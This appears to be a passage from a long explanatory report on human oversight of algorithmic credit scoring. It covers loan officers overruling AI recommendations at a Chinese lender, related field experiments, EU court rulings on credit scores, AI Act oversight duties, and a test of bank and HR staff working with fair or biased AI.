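The other explanation is that people can process only so much information. A borrower with a poor credit history, an unsteady income and several debts is harder to assess than one who has always paid on time. In the lowest quarter of credit scores, the machine's profit advantage was 4.1 points, compared with 1.9 in the highest quarter. According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but as loans became riskier and more complex, people did much worse while the machine's performance stayed fairly stable.

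This counts against the common view that difficult cases need a human, who might notice details that a machine overlooks. An underwriter who receives an application from a dealer probably learns little about the borrower beyond what is in the file, and a machine can combine those facts more consistently than a person can. The case for a human is stronger when the person can learn something that isn't in the file.

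### When an override pays

Suppose a lender earns 8,000 yuan on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 40,000 on one that defaults. If p is the probability of default, the lender breaks even when

8,000 × (1 − p) = 40,000 × p.

This gives p = 8,000 ÷ 48,000, or 16.7%. A credit model puts one applicant's risk at 20%. At that risk, the lender would lose 1,600 yuan on average, so the model recommends rejection. A loan officer who wants to approve the loan needs information that brings the risk below 16.7%.

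In an interview, the officer learns that the applicant's brother is willing to help with repayments. Such soft information is useful only if it is more common among borrowers who repay than among those who default. Suppose that, among applicants with the same model score, 30% of those who repay have a supportive relative, compared with 20% of those who default. The applicant's 20% risk of default before the interview is equivalent to odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying these odds by 20 ÷ 30 gives 0.167, or a 14.3% risk, which is low enough to make the loan worthwhile.

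The same fact would not justify every override:

| Model's estimate | Repaying borrowers with support | Defaulting borrowers with support | Risk after the interview | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 20% | 14.3% | 1,143 yuan |
| 20% | 30% | 27% | 18.4% | −816 yuan |
| 40% | 30% | 20% | 30.8% | −6,769 yuan |

In the second row, family support hardly distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones. This could easily happen in practice, because applicants who want a loan have a reason to say that a brother will help. In the third row, the evidence is as good as in the first, but the model's estimate is too far above the line for that evidence to bring it below. An officer also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice, as radiologists did with chest X-rays. If the model's data already include regular transfers from the brother's bank account, his promise should change the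 estimate less than it does in the table.

A single default does not prove that an override was wrong, since one in seven borrowers with a 14.3% risk will default. Even a hundred overrides may not show whether the officer's information was useful. About 14 of the borrowers would default if the information was as good as in the first row, compared with 20 if it was worthless, and chance could hide that difference.

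### A Chinese lender that brought loan officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender in Zhejiang province that has tried three ways of dividing loan decisions between loan officers and AI. Its applicants are small-business owners who typically want to borrow several hundred thousand yuan. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, AI has made a recommendation and a loan officer has made the final decision.

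The company brought people back for two reasons. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset high risk by charging more. Competition had also pushed the company towards a wider range of small businesses, for which it expected soft information to matter more. It hired experienced officers from other financial institutions rather than rehiring its earlier staff.

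The AI system uses more than 20,000 variables, including credit registry data and records of personal spending. It recommends approval or rejection and, in either case, suggests an amount, an interest rate and a repayment period. The company then randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who helped them apply, called the customer officer. The loan officer can change any part of the recommendation but must write down the reasons.

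Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were much more generous than the AI:

| Average | AI recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length of credit line | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of these borrowers, so the officers were willing to overrule it, usually to lend more. The company told the researchers that officers rarely turned down applicants whom the AI had approved.

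### Calculating the profit an officer adds

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the lender had followed the AI's advice. Chen and colleagues therefore compare each loan's actual profit with an estimate of its profit on the AI's terms. Profit is the present value of everything the borrower pays, including anything recovered after a default, minus the amount lent. An officer's contribution is:

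(actual profit − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount lent × 100.

In one case from the paper, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the lender made 5,933 yuan. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, the researchers assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much under it, 50,000 yuan. That loan would have earned 3,491 yuan at the AI's rate. The officer's contribution was therefore 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

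In this case, the officer increased profit by lending more money at a lower rate, but the AI's loan would have earned more per yuan. If the lender had lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar customer on the AI's terms, it would have made 6,982 yuan in total, more than it made with the officer's loan. The calculation is fair if the lender has plenty of money and too few customers, which is plausible for a company trying to grow, but it overstates the officers' contribution if money is scarce.

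The results depend heavily on differences in loan size, which, together with the controls, account for about 37% of the variation in officers' contributions. When Chen and colleagues instead assumed that a borrower would draw the same amount under either limit, unless the AI's limit was too low, their findings became much weaker.

For applicants the AI would have rejected, the researchers assume the lender would have lent to someone else at the previous month's average rate. They still use the actual borrower's repayment record, scaled to the loan size the AI suggested. This is a rough substitute for an unknown customer's record, and it affects three-fifths of the sample.

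### A small average gain and many losses

The lender made an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 on the AI's terms. The officers therefore added 1,044 yuan per loan, or 8.6%. As a share of the amount lent, their contribution averaged only 0.21 percentage points across loans.

Results varied widely around the average. Officers increased profit on 57% of loans and reduced it on 43%. After the researchers trimmed the most extreme values, the largest reduction was 23.6% of the amount lent, about twice the largest increase of 11.4%.

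The AI's rejections also contained useful information. Loans that it had rejected but officers approved were less profitable than loans that both approved, though they could still be worth making.

They could be profitable partly because the company almost always recovers the principal, the sum it lent. If a borrower falls behind and does not respond, its staff may contact the borrower's relatives and business associates to apply social pressure. The company can also go to court, and China doesn't allow personal bankruptcy. In the invented example, if a default cost the lender 8,000 yuan instead of 40,000, it would break even at a default risk of 50%. Generous lending could then raise profits while leaving many borrowers in trouble, and the researchers' measure would include only the profits.

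### Soft information, personal ties and tiredness

Chen and colleagues examined when officers did better or worse. To identify soft information, research assistants sorted 2,000 of the officers' written comments by topic, and the team trained a language model on the sorted comments to classify the rest. The table shows how the officers' contribution differed between loans with and without each feature, after adjusting for the month, the borrower's industry and the individual officer.

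| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in contribution (percentage points of amount lent) |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +0.46 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Comment is among the longest quarter | 25% | +0.37 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | 14% | +0.22 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
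| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals | 41% | −0.70 |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Approval comes just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.39 |
| Approval comes at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 |

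The comments show some of what officers learn in their interviews. In one, an officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of a house renovation that was now finished. Chen and colleagues also quote an officer who wrote that a borrower in food processing had a son willing to share the interest payments. A model's data may include the extra debt but not the reason for it or the son's willingness to help.

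A personal connection can give an officer information or a reason to be lenient. Decisions were better for referred borrowers, perhaps because the person who recommends a borrower risks their own reputation. They were worse when the officer and borrower came from the same province. If officers had learned a lot about borrowers from their own province, those decisions should have been better, so favouritism is the more likely explanation.

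Pressure to approve loans also seems to have done harm. The company showed each officer's progress in real time on a large screen, and officers behind their colleagues' usual pace contributed less, much like the car underwriters who wanted to win bids. In remote areas, officers rarely visited the customer officers, who may have been freer to misdescribe applicants.

Chen and colleagues attribute the poorer results at peak hours and around holidays to mental fatigue. That is plausible, but no one measured the officers' fatigue. The company randomly assigned applications to officers but not to hours, so officers may have reviewed different kinds of loans at busy times.

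Together with the controls, all these features account for only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions. They may help a lender decide which overrides to review, but they are far too weak to predict whether a particular override will make money.

### Did the officers distrust the AI?

The two measures of algorithm aversion are whether a borrower has loans elsewhere and whether the officer asks for documents the AI has already processed, but neither measures distrust very well.

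The researchers reason that AI is better at assessing borrowers with loans elsewhere, whose cases are more complicated, and that officers should know this because a tag on their screen identifies these borrowers. An officer who still changes the recommendation as much as usual may therefore be averse to algorithms. But an officer who respects the AI could also misjudge how several debts interact. In the car-loan experiment, people did worse on complex applications even with no AI advice to distrust, so limited ability to process information may explain the result just as well.

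Asking for documents is closer to distrust because it is something the officer does, but it could equally be sensible checking. An officer might ask for a bank statement because the applicant's story doesn't match the figures, or because the interview revealed little. Officers who asked for documents were indeed less likely to have recorded soft information or a referral. When Chen and colleagues analysed all the features together, the difference for document requests shrank from −0.48 to −0.20 and was no longer statistically clear.

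One officer gave some direct evidence of distrust, telling the researchers that, with over ten years of experience, "we have better judgement than the model." Chen and colleagues also suggest that some officers may change recommendations to prove their worth and keep their jobs, which would be an agency problem rather than distrust. To separate these motives, the lender could record officers' decisions before and after they see the AI's recommendation, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews, and ask them how much they trust it.

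### What approved loans leave out

The data contain no rejected applications, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping them. Chen and colleagues argue that this hardly matters. If officers rarely reject applicants the AI approved, then nearly all the missing applicants were rejected by both the officer and the AI, and an officer who agrees with the AI adds nothing to its decision.

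Liu (2026), in a discussion also titled *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, accepts this argument for the average contribution but not for the factors behind it. Suppose officers approve a borrower whom the AI rejected only when they hear something encouraging. The sample then leaves out rejected borrowers whose stories failed to persuade the officers, and this selection would make soft information look more valuable than it is.

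Liu thinks the results may understate the harm from personal ties and sales pressure. The direction of the error is unclear for algorithm aversion, because an officer who distrusts the AI can approve borrowers it rejected or reject borrowers it approved, and the data contain only the approvals. Liu suggests that the company report how many AI-approved applicants its officers turned down. If the share is below 5%, the problem is small, but 20–30% would call for much more caution.

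Liu's main objection is that the researchers assume a borrower who defaulted on the officer's loan would also have defaulted on the AI's, even if the AI's loan was smaller. Suppose the AI's loan is 100,000 yuan, an officer doubles it, the borrower can't afford the larger payments, and the lender loses 40,000. The researchers would assume a loss of 20,000 on the AI's loan, so the override would appear to cost 20,000. But if the borrower would have repaid the smaller loan and earned the lender 7,000, the override cost 47,000.

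Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 15,513 loans without a default, which the company defines as a payment more than ten days late. Most of the patterns remained, although three of the twelve were no longer statistically clear. But this check excludes any defaults that an officer's generosity may have caused, so it supports the findings about ordinary loans more than the claim that officers add profit overall.

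### Assessing officers on defaults as well as approvals

Before July 2024, the company had no formal policy for assessing loan officers, and the number of loans they approved was an important target. From July 1, it gave equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months. An officer who approved a bad loan to catch up with colleagues could now expect it to hurt a later assessment.

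| Difference in contribution (percentage points) | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Business prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Same home province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Behind colleagues in approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asks for processed documents | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Peak hour | 0.00 | −0.60 |

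Officers apparently made better use of what they heard about a borrower's family and business, and favoured people from their own province less, which is consistent with greater care. But pressure to keep up with colleagues was associated with a larger loss than before, perhaps because the number of approvals still counted for half of the assessment and the screen was still there.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the next two rows that the new policy made algorithm aversion worse. Officers who are responsible for defaults may well prefer their own judgement, just as students in the German experiments chose a human more often when the stakes were higher. But the doubts about these measures apply here too, because officers may simply have requested documents more often in difficult cases once they had more to lose.

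The comparison also covers only two consecutive half-years. The company separated its loan officers from its sales department at about the same time, which could have reduced the pressure to approve loans even without the new policy. Because the researchers excluded loans that still had balances not yet due, the later sample probably contains more loans that borrowers repaid quickly. The figures suggest that incentives affect the quality of overrides, but they don't show that the new policy raised total profit.

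### Giving suppliers a slider

In *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta tested the effect of discretion in an experiment with 428 US companies. The companies offered trade credit, a form of lending in which a seller lets other businesses pay for goods later. They subscribed to a service that used AI to predict whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit.

In November 2018, the service gave a randomly chosen half of the companies a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. It told them to use their expertise and private information. The other half saw the recommendation as a fixed number. Neither group knew about the experiment.

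The companies without the slider could still depart from the recommendation, though many needed a manager's approval. Before the experiment, the actual credit in both groups differed from the recommended limit by about 51% on average. The slider widened this difference by 18 percentage points. The companies with the slider did not lend more in total. They cut many customers' credit a little and raised a smaller number of limits by a lot.

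Over the next two months, companies with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in late payments than those without it. The average credit score of their customers also improved by 2–3 points more on a 100-point scale. So, on average, these lenders seem to have known something useful that the AI had missed.

More discretion helped with private firms that had no social media accounts, but it made no clear difference for listed companies or private firms with accounts. Costello and colleagues take this as a sign that AI can now use public information that was once hard to put into a model, so people have an advantage only with the most obscure borrowers.

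"Difficult" means something different here than in the car loan experiment, where people did worst on difficult cases, so the two results may not conflict. A supplier deals with its customers regularly and may hear about their plans, while a car underwriter mostly works from a file. A model probably has the advantage when a case is difficult because there are many facts to combine, but a person may do better when important facts are missing from the data and the person can obtain them.

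The slider worsened payments and credit scores among customers whom many suppliers were competing to serve, compared with similar customers in the other group. Yet orders at companies with the slider grew by 68% more, a large difference for such a short period. The data don't show which customers placed the extra orders, but a supplier may reasonably accept some late payments to win a sale. The AI predicted late payment, not sales, so an override that seems to misjudge risk may still have been good for business.

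The experiment was short, and trade credit usually carries no interest, so the results may not apply to bank loans. The researchers did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, although an automated search for the groups most affected by the slider found similar ones. Costello served on the advisory board of the company that sells the credit scores.

LendingClub, a US online lender, randomly selects some borrowers for human review after an algorithm has set their interest rate. *Second Opinions* (2026) found that reviewers charged higher rates than the algorithm did to borrowers with identical credit profiles, and that their changes helped to predict who would default. A higher rate can itself make a loan harder to repay, but the study attributes the result mainly to reviewers' ability to recognise risk. These reviewers were stricter than the algorithm, whereas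 the Zhejiang officers were more generous.

### Showing officers the model's reasons

If most of an algorithm's recommendations are right, a loan officer gains little by disagreeing often. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment on how to make disagreement more useful. Evaluators assessed loan applications with help from an algorithm. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about the applicant (limited or rich) and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons, which gave four combinations.

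Evaluators working with the algorithm made better decisions than either did alone. Evaluators often disagreed with the algorithm because they approached a case differently, but these disagreements did not improve the results. They did better when they disagreed because the algorithm's output seemed inconsistent. As a hypothetical example, the algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant even though most of the factors it lists as important are in the applicant's favour.

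In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which people corrected its mistakes. Seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators' overrides more selective and more likely to be right, without making them much more frequent. Evaluators rejected fewer good borrowers and did not approve significantly more bad ones. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

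The model's reasons gave evaluators something specific to check, which a general rise or fall in trust would not have done. But reasons can help only when an error leaves some sign. If a model is wrong because its data don't include a lawsuit, its reasons may still look consistent.

*1 + 1 > 2?* describes another field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company, in which human evaluators added no value when they received only extensive information or only the machine's explanations. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than when the machine decided alone. These evaluators noticed connections between new facts about a borrower and others that had been easy to overlook, and used them to correct the machine's mistakes. Giving loan officers explanations may therefore help little unless they also have enough information about the borrower to test those explanations.

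## A court ruling on credit scores, and a test of human oversight with bank staff

The Zhejiang lender brought loan officers back because it expected them to improve business. In the European Union, a lender may have to involve a person even if this is unprofitable, because people there have rights against decisions that a computer makes alone. In December 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision, even if a bank formally makes the final one. These rights rest partly on the hope that a person will correct a faulty system. In a test by European Commission researchers, 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one.

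### A refused loan in Germany

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

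The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

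In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision of this kind. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA calculated that probability automatically. The score also affected applicants significantly, since the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application if the score is too low.

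The judges were also concerned about a gap in the law that would leave applicants unable to get an explanation of their score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had reached the score, and the bank generally could not, because it does not have that information.

The ruling still allows credit scores, but where lenders draw strongly on a score, a bureau may calculate it only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about whether German law met the second condition, because that law regulated how companies use scores but not how bureaus calculate them.

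### How much reliance makes a score the decision

The judges did not say how often a bank has to follow a score before the score counts as the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks do. If a bank's staff regularly approved people with low scores, calculating the same score might not count as a decision. The legal status of an AI output can therefore depend on how much people rely on it.

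The share of cases where a bank's decision matches the score is a poor measure of this reliance. Suppose 100 applicants score below a bank's cut-off and the bank refuses 95 of them. If its staff would have refused 90 of those 95 based on income and debts alone, the score changed the outcome for only five people. If the staff looked only at the score, it determined all 95 refusals.

*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from HIIG, a German research institute for internet and society, describes how German banks commonly divide lending decisions between software and staff. The bank feeds the credit bureau's score into its own traffic-light system, which approves green applications, rejects red ones and leaves yellow ones to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff can see the score but have no authority over green or red applications. An applicant with a red light may therefore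 talk at length with a bank employee even though no person has judged the application.

There are exceptions. One bank adviser told the institute's researchers about parents on parental leave who seemed ineligible for a mortgage until a caseworker suggested processing their application manually. Their income had presumably fallen only temporarily, which fixed rules can easily miss.

Most of these banks' systems apply fixed if-then rules rather than AI that learns from data. Article 22 covers both because it applies to any automated processing. The researchers also found that some employees did not know which kind of system their bank used or what its limits were. These employees may accept the system's recommendations uncritically or doubt them too much.

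### An explanation that the applicant can use

People need to know what produced a score before they can contest it. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling on the case of an Austrian customer. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

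The CJEU held that she had a right to a concise, plain-language explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

For example, an applicant might learn that she scored 560, that the operator required 600, and that she would have scored 610 without a debt listed as unpaid. If she has paid that debt, she knows what to dispute. She might never have found the error from a formula with hundreds of variables.

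However, this kind of explanation can't establish that a score is accurate. The applicant learns what would have changed her result, but not whether people with her score usually fail to pay. To find that out, someone would have to compare many customers' scores with whether they later paid. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the company to disclose much more, including the formula, the value it gave to each factor and a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over about a year. That would have helped the customer check whether the explanation was true.

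A company can't refuse to explain just by calling its method a trade secret, as SCHUFA did with OQ. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and may let the company keep some of the information secret.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), a newer law on consumer credit, goes further than Article 22 because it applies even when the decision is not solely automated, such as when a bank employee clicks "reject". A consumer can ask for human intervention whenever the lender's credit check involves automated processing of personal data. The lender must then explain the assessment clearly, listen to the consumer's point of view and, on request, review both the assessment and the decision.

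These rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), so there has been little time to see how well the reviews work. Reviewers will not be able to approve applicants out of sympathy alone, because a lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the repayments. The lender must also make that assessment in the consumer's interest. Chen and colleagues judged the Zhejiang officers' overrides by a different standard, the lender's profit.

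### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The rights above belong to the person whom a decision affects. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for the companies that make and use "high-risk" AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, a company must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
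- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

The organisation that uses the system must also choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 mentions over-reliance on AI but not under-reliance, which Agarwal and colleagues seem to have found among radiologists. A hospital whose staff rejected most correct outputs might still meet every requirement on the list, unless a regulator decided that the staff were misinterpreting the outputs.

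Awareness of automation bias may not protect people from it either. All the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had trained in evaluating a chatbot's answers, yet those who received flawed advice still did worse than the others. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for when oversight is effective, or for when overseers recognise automation bias. A hospital could therefore show a regulator that all its staff had attended a course without knowing whether they caught more errors.

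Credit scoring is high-risk under the act if the system's purpose is to evaluate the creditworthiness of people rather than companies. Systems for detecting financial fraud are an exception, as Statewatch's *Annex I* confirms. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human to the process isn't enough to take a system out of this category. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks may qualify for an exemption, but not if they profile people. The CJEU has found that SCHUFA's scoring is profiling, so the exemption will probably be of little use to credit bureaus.

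Loans to companies fall outside the category, even when the system assesses an owner who is backing the loan. Sole traders count as natural persons, but the draft excludes systems that assess them using only business data. The owner of a small firm could therefore have less protection when borrowing for the business than for a family car, although losing the business might be much worse.

The act classifies medical AI using a separate list of products, including medical devices, that already have their own safety laws. AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before it goes on sale.

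None of these duties applies to credit scoring or medical devices yet. They were due to begin applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These are the dates now in force, alongside the rights that applicants already have:

| Rule | When it applies to a case | What it provides | Start date |
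|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision has a significant effect on someone | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | May 2018 |
| Consumer credit directive, Article 18 | A credit check involves automated processing | An explanation and a human review on request | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14, credit scoring | A system's purpose is to assess people's creditworthiness | Overseers who can understand, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 |
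| AI Act, Article 14, medical devices | AI is part of a device that needs outside assessment | The same | 2 August 2028 |

Even after those dates, the act will not cover high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank could use a credit model from 2027 for years without any duty under Article 14. This exemption could depend on whether routine retraining on new loans counts as a significant change.

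The 2026 amendments also softened the duty to educate staff about AI. Employers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level. The Commission can also limit some duties, including those in Article 14, for products whose own safety laws give equal protection.

LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports a proposal that might remove medical devices from the scope of Article 14 by moving them to a part of the product list to which the article does not directly apply. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery there, but not medical devices.

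### The American rules

US law has no general equivalent of Article 22. However, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. This duty resembles the one in the Austrian case, but it does not entitle the applicant to have a person reconsider the decision.

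The Food and Drug Administration's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software explains which programs the agency regulates as medical devices. A program that makes recommendations to clinicians can fall outside that category if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify for this exemption, so software for reading X-rays and mammograms remains a medical device.

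In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation can help exempt software from regulation. Under the European Commission's draft, human involvement alone does not make a credit model any less high-risk. The evidence supports the Commission's caution, because doctors who can check a chatbot's advice often miss its errors.

### Banking and human-resources staff with a fair or biased AI

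The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acting as applicants.

As job applicants, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. As borrowers, they received 100 points, worth €4.30, which an investment tripled to 300. They could return any amount to the lender, and on average they returned 108 points.

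The researchers used these results to train AI models that predicted which applicants would perform best. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The generic lending model, which discriminated, was right in 91.7% of cases, and the fair one in 84.5%. Both figures may be too high, because the team had too little data to set some aside for a separate test. Still, the generic model appears to have been more accurate, so it was faulty only in that it was unfair.

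In the summer of 2023, 705 banking professionals and 706 human-resources professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and picked one person from each pair to lend to or hire. The researchers assigned 460 participants to decide alone, 474 to use a fair AI and 477 to use a generic one. The AI graded both applicants and showed how each characteristic had affected the grade. Participants with the generic AI read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

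In a conference summary, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. But those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

Participants without AI favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. The warning did not stop the AI from influencing them.

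Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, to about the same degree with a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. Before making any choices, they had told the researchers which characteristics were important to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign that participants used a fair AI to discriminate more precisely, which they had worried might happen if people treated its grades as a baseline and then adjusted them for the applicants they liked. Participants did follow the generic AI more often when it favored the same applicants they did, but this doesn't show that they trusted it more. Someone who prefers German applicants and never looks at the AI's grades will still agree more often with an AI that favors Germans.

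### What a 55% agreement rate means

A participant who chose between two applicants by tossing a coin would agree with the AI half the time. One who followed the AI in 10 of 100 pairs and ignored it in the other 90 would agree with it in about 55, because about 45 of those 90 choices would match by chance. The real participants therefore seem to have largely ignored both kinds of AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

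EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This finding is less alarming in one respect, because the experiment doesn't show how much of the AI's discrimination the participants removed. Nobody measured the results of letting the AI decide alone.

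The professionals may have removed most of the AI's bias. Suppose that, in 100 pairs of a man and a woman, professionals working alone would choose the man 48 times and a biased AI would choose him 80 times. If the professionals adopt the AI's choice in a tenth of the pairs, they will choose the man about 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 80 ≈ 51 times. Their slight preference for women has become a slight preference for men, much as in the experiment, but the result is still far closer to an even split than the AI's own choices.

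An overseer who gives every AI the same small weight limits the damage from a bad one but would also waste most of the benefit of a good one. Participants knew which kind of AI they had, and with calibrated trust they would have given more weight to the fair one, at least on questions of fairness.

### Objections to the experiment

The choices affected what people were paid, though only a few euros were at stake. Bank staff received the amount that one of their chosen borrowers had repaid, human-resources staff earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and the applicants' own pay depended on being chosen. Professionals might be more careful with a real mortgage, or they might ignore the AI even more. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people were more willing to accept AI support for trivial decisions, as were the students in the German experiments on algorithm aversion.

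Participants had no training in overseeing an AI and no rules on when to overrule it. The interviewees asked for such guidance, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Article 14 would require a bank to prepare its overseers, so in this respect the experiment doesn't test what the article requires. It may be a fair test of what happens when an employer assigns someone to oversee an AI without that preparation.

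A more serious problem is the lack of accountability, since no manager would examine the choices for bias and no rejected applicant could complain. The researchers paid participants for picking productive workers and reliable borrowers, not for fairness, and the discriminatory AI was good at identifying both. Interviewees also said they saw their role as representing their employer and would not challenge its guidelines. A bank that checked its officers' decisions for discrimination might get different results, much as the Zhejiang officers seem to have favoured people from their own province less once defaults counted in their assessments.

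The participants also had no information about the applicants beyond what the generic AI had. They couldn't ask a borrower about a lawsuit or a gap in employment, although loan officers in other studies seem to have done best when they had information that the model lacked. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether people can correct a model's predictions, but better evidence that they won't reliably correct its biases, because they had all the information they needed to notice them.

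### Reasons for a human other than accuracy

There is a strong case against requiring a person to check every AI decision. The checks take time, and the person may add new errors or prejudices. At the US car lender, the machine's loans were more profitable when no underwriter was involved. An overseer can also make a bad system look safe, then take the blame for an error they had little chance of noticing.

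Some critics therefore want organisations to justify using an AI system before introducing it, then keep measuring its results, instead of relying on each employee's vigilance. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations monitor decisions for bias and review the cases in which staff overrule the AI. This would reveal a pattern, such as a preference for one nationality, that nobody could detect in a single decision.

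But monitoring averages does little for an individual whose file is wrong. OQ believed that some of SCHUFA's data about her were incorrect. A model may be right about 95% of applicants and still be unable to detect that it has attributed a stranger's debt to one of them. Often only the applicant knows about the error, and she needs someone with the authority to correct the file and reconsider the loan. Complaints also give a lender some evidence of wrongful refusals that it would otherwise never discover.

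A lender can make its decisions contestable without having a person check every application. Suppose it refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applications, and 5% of the refused applicants ask for a review. At half an hour each, the 150 reviews take 75 hours, compared with 5,000 hours to review every application. With the time saved, the lender could spend much longer on each disputed case and obtain information that the model never had.

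Reviewing decisions only on request can also leave errors uncorrected. People who don't know that their data are wrong may not ask for a review, and those who complain may be more confident or better educated than those who don't. Borrowers whose loans are too large for them have little reason to object until they fall behind on payments. A reviewer who only looks at the same score again will probably reach the same decision.

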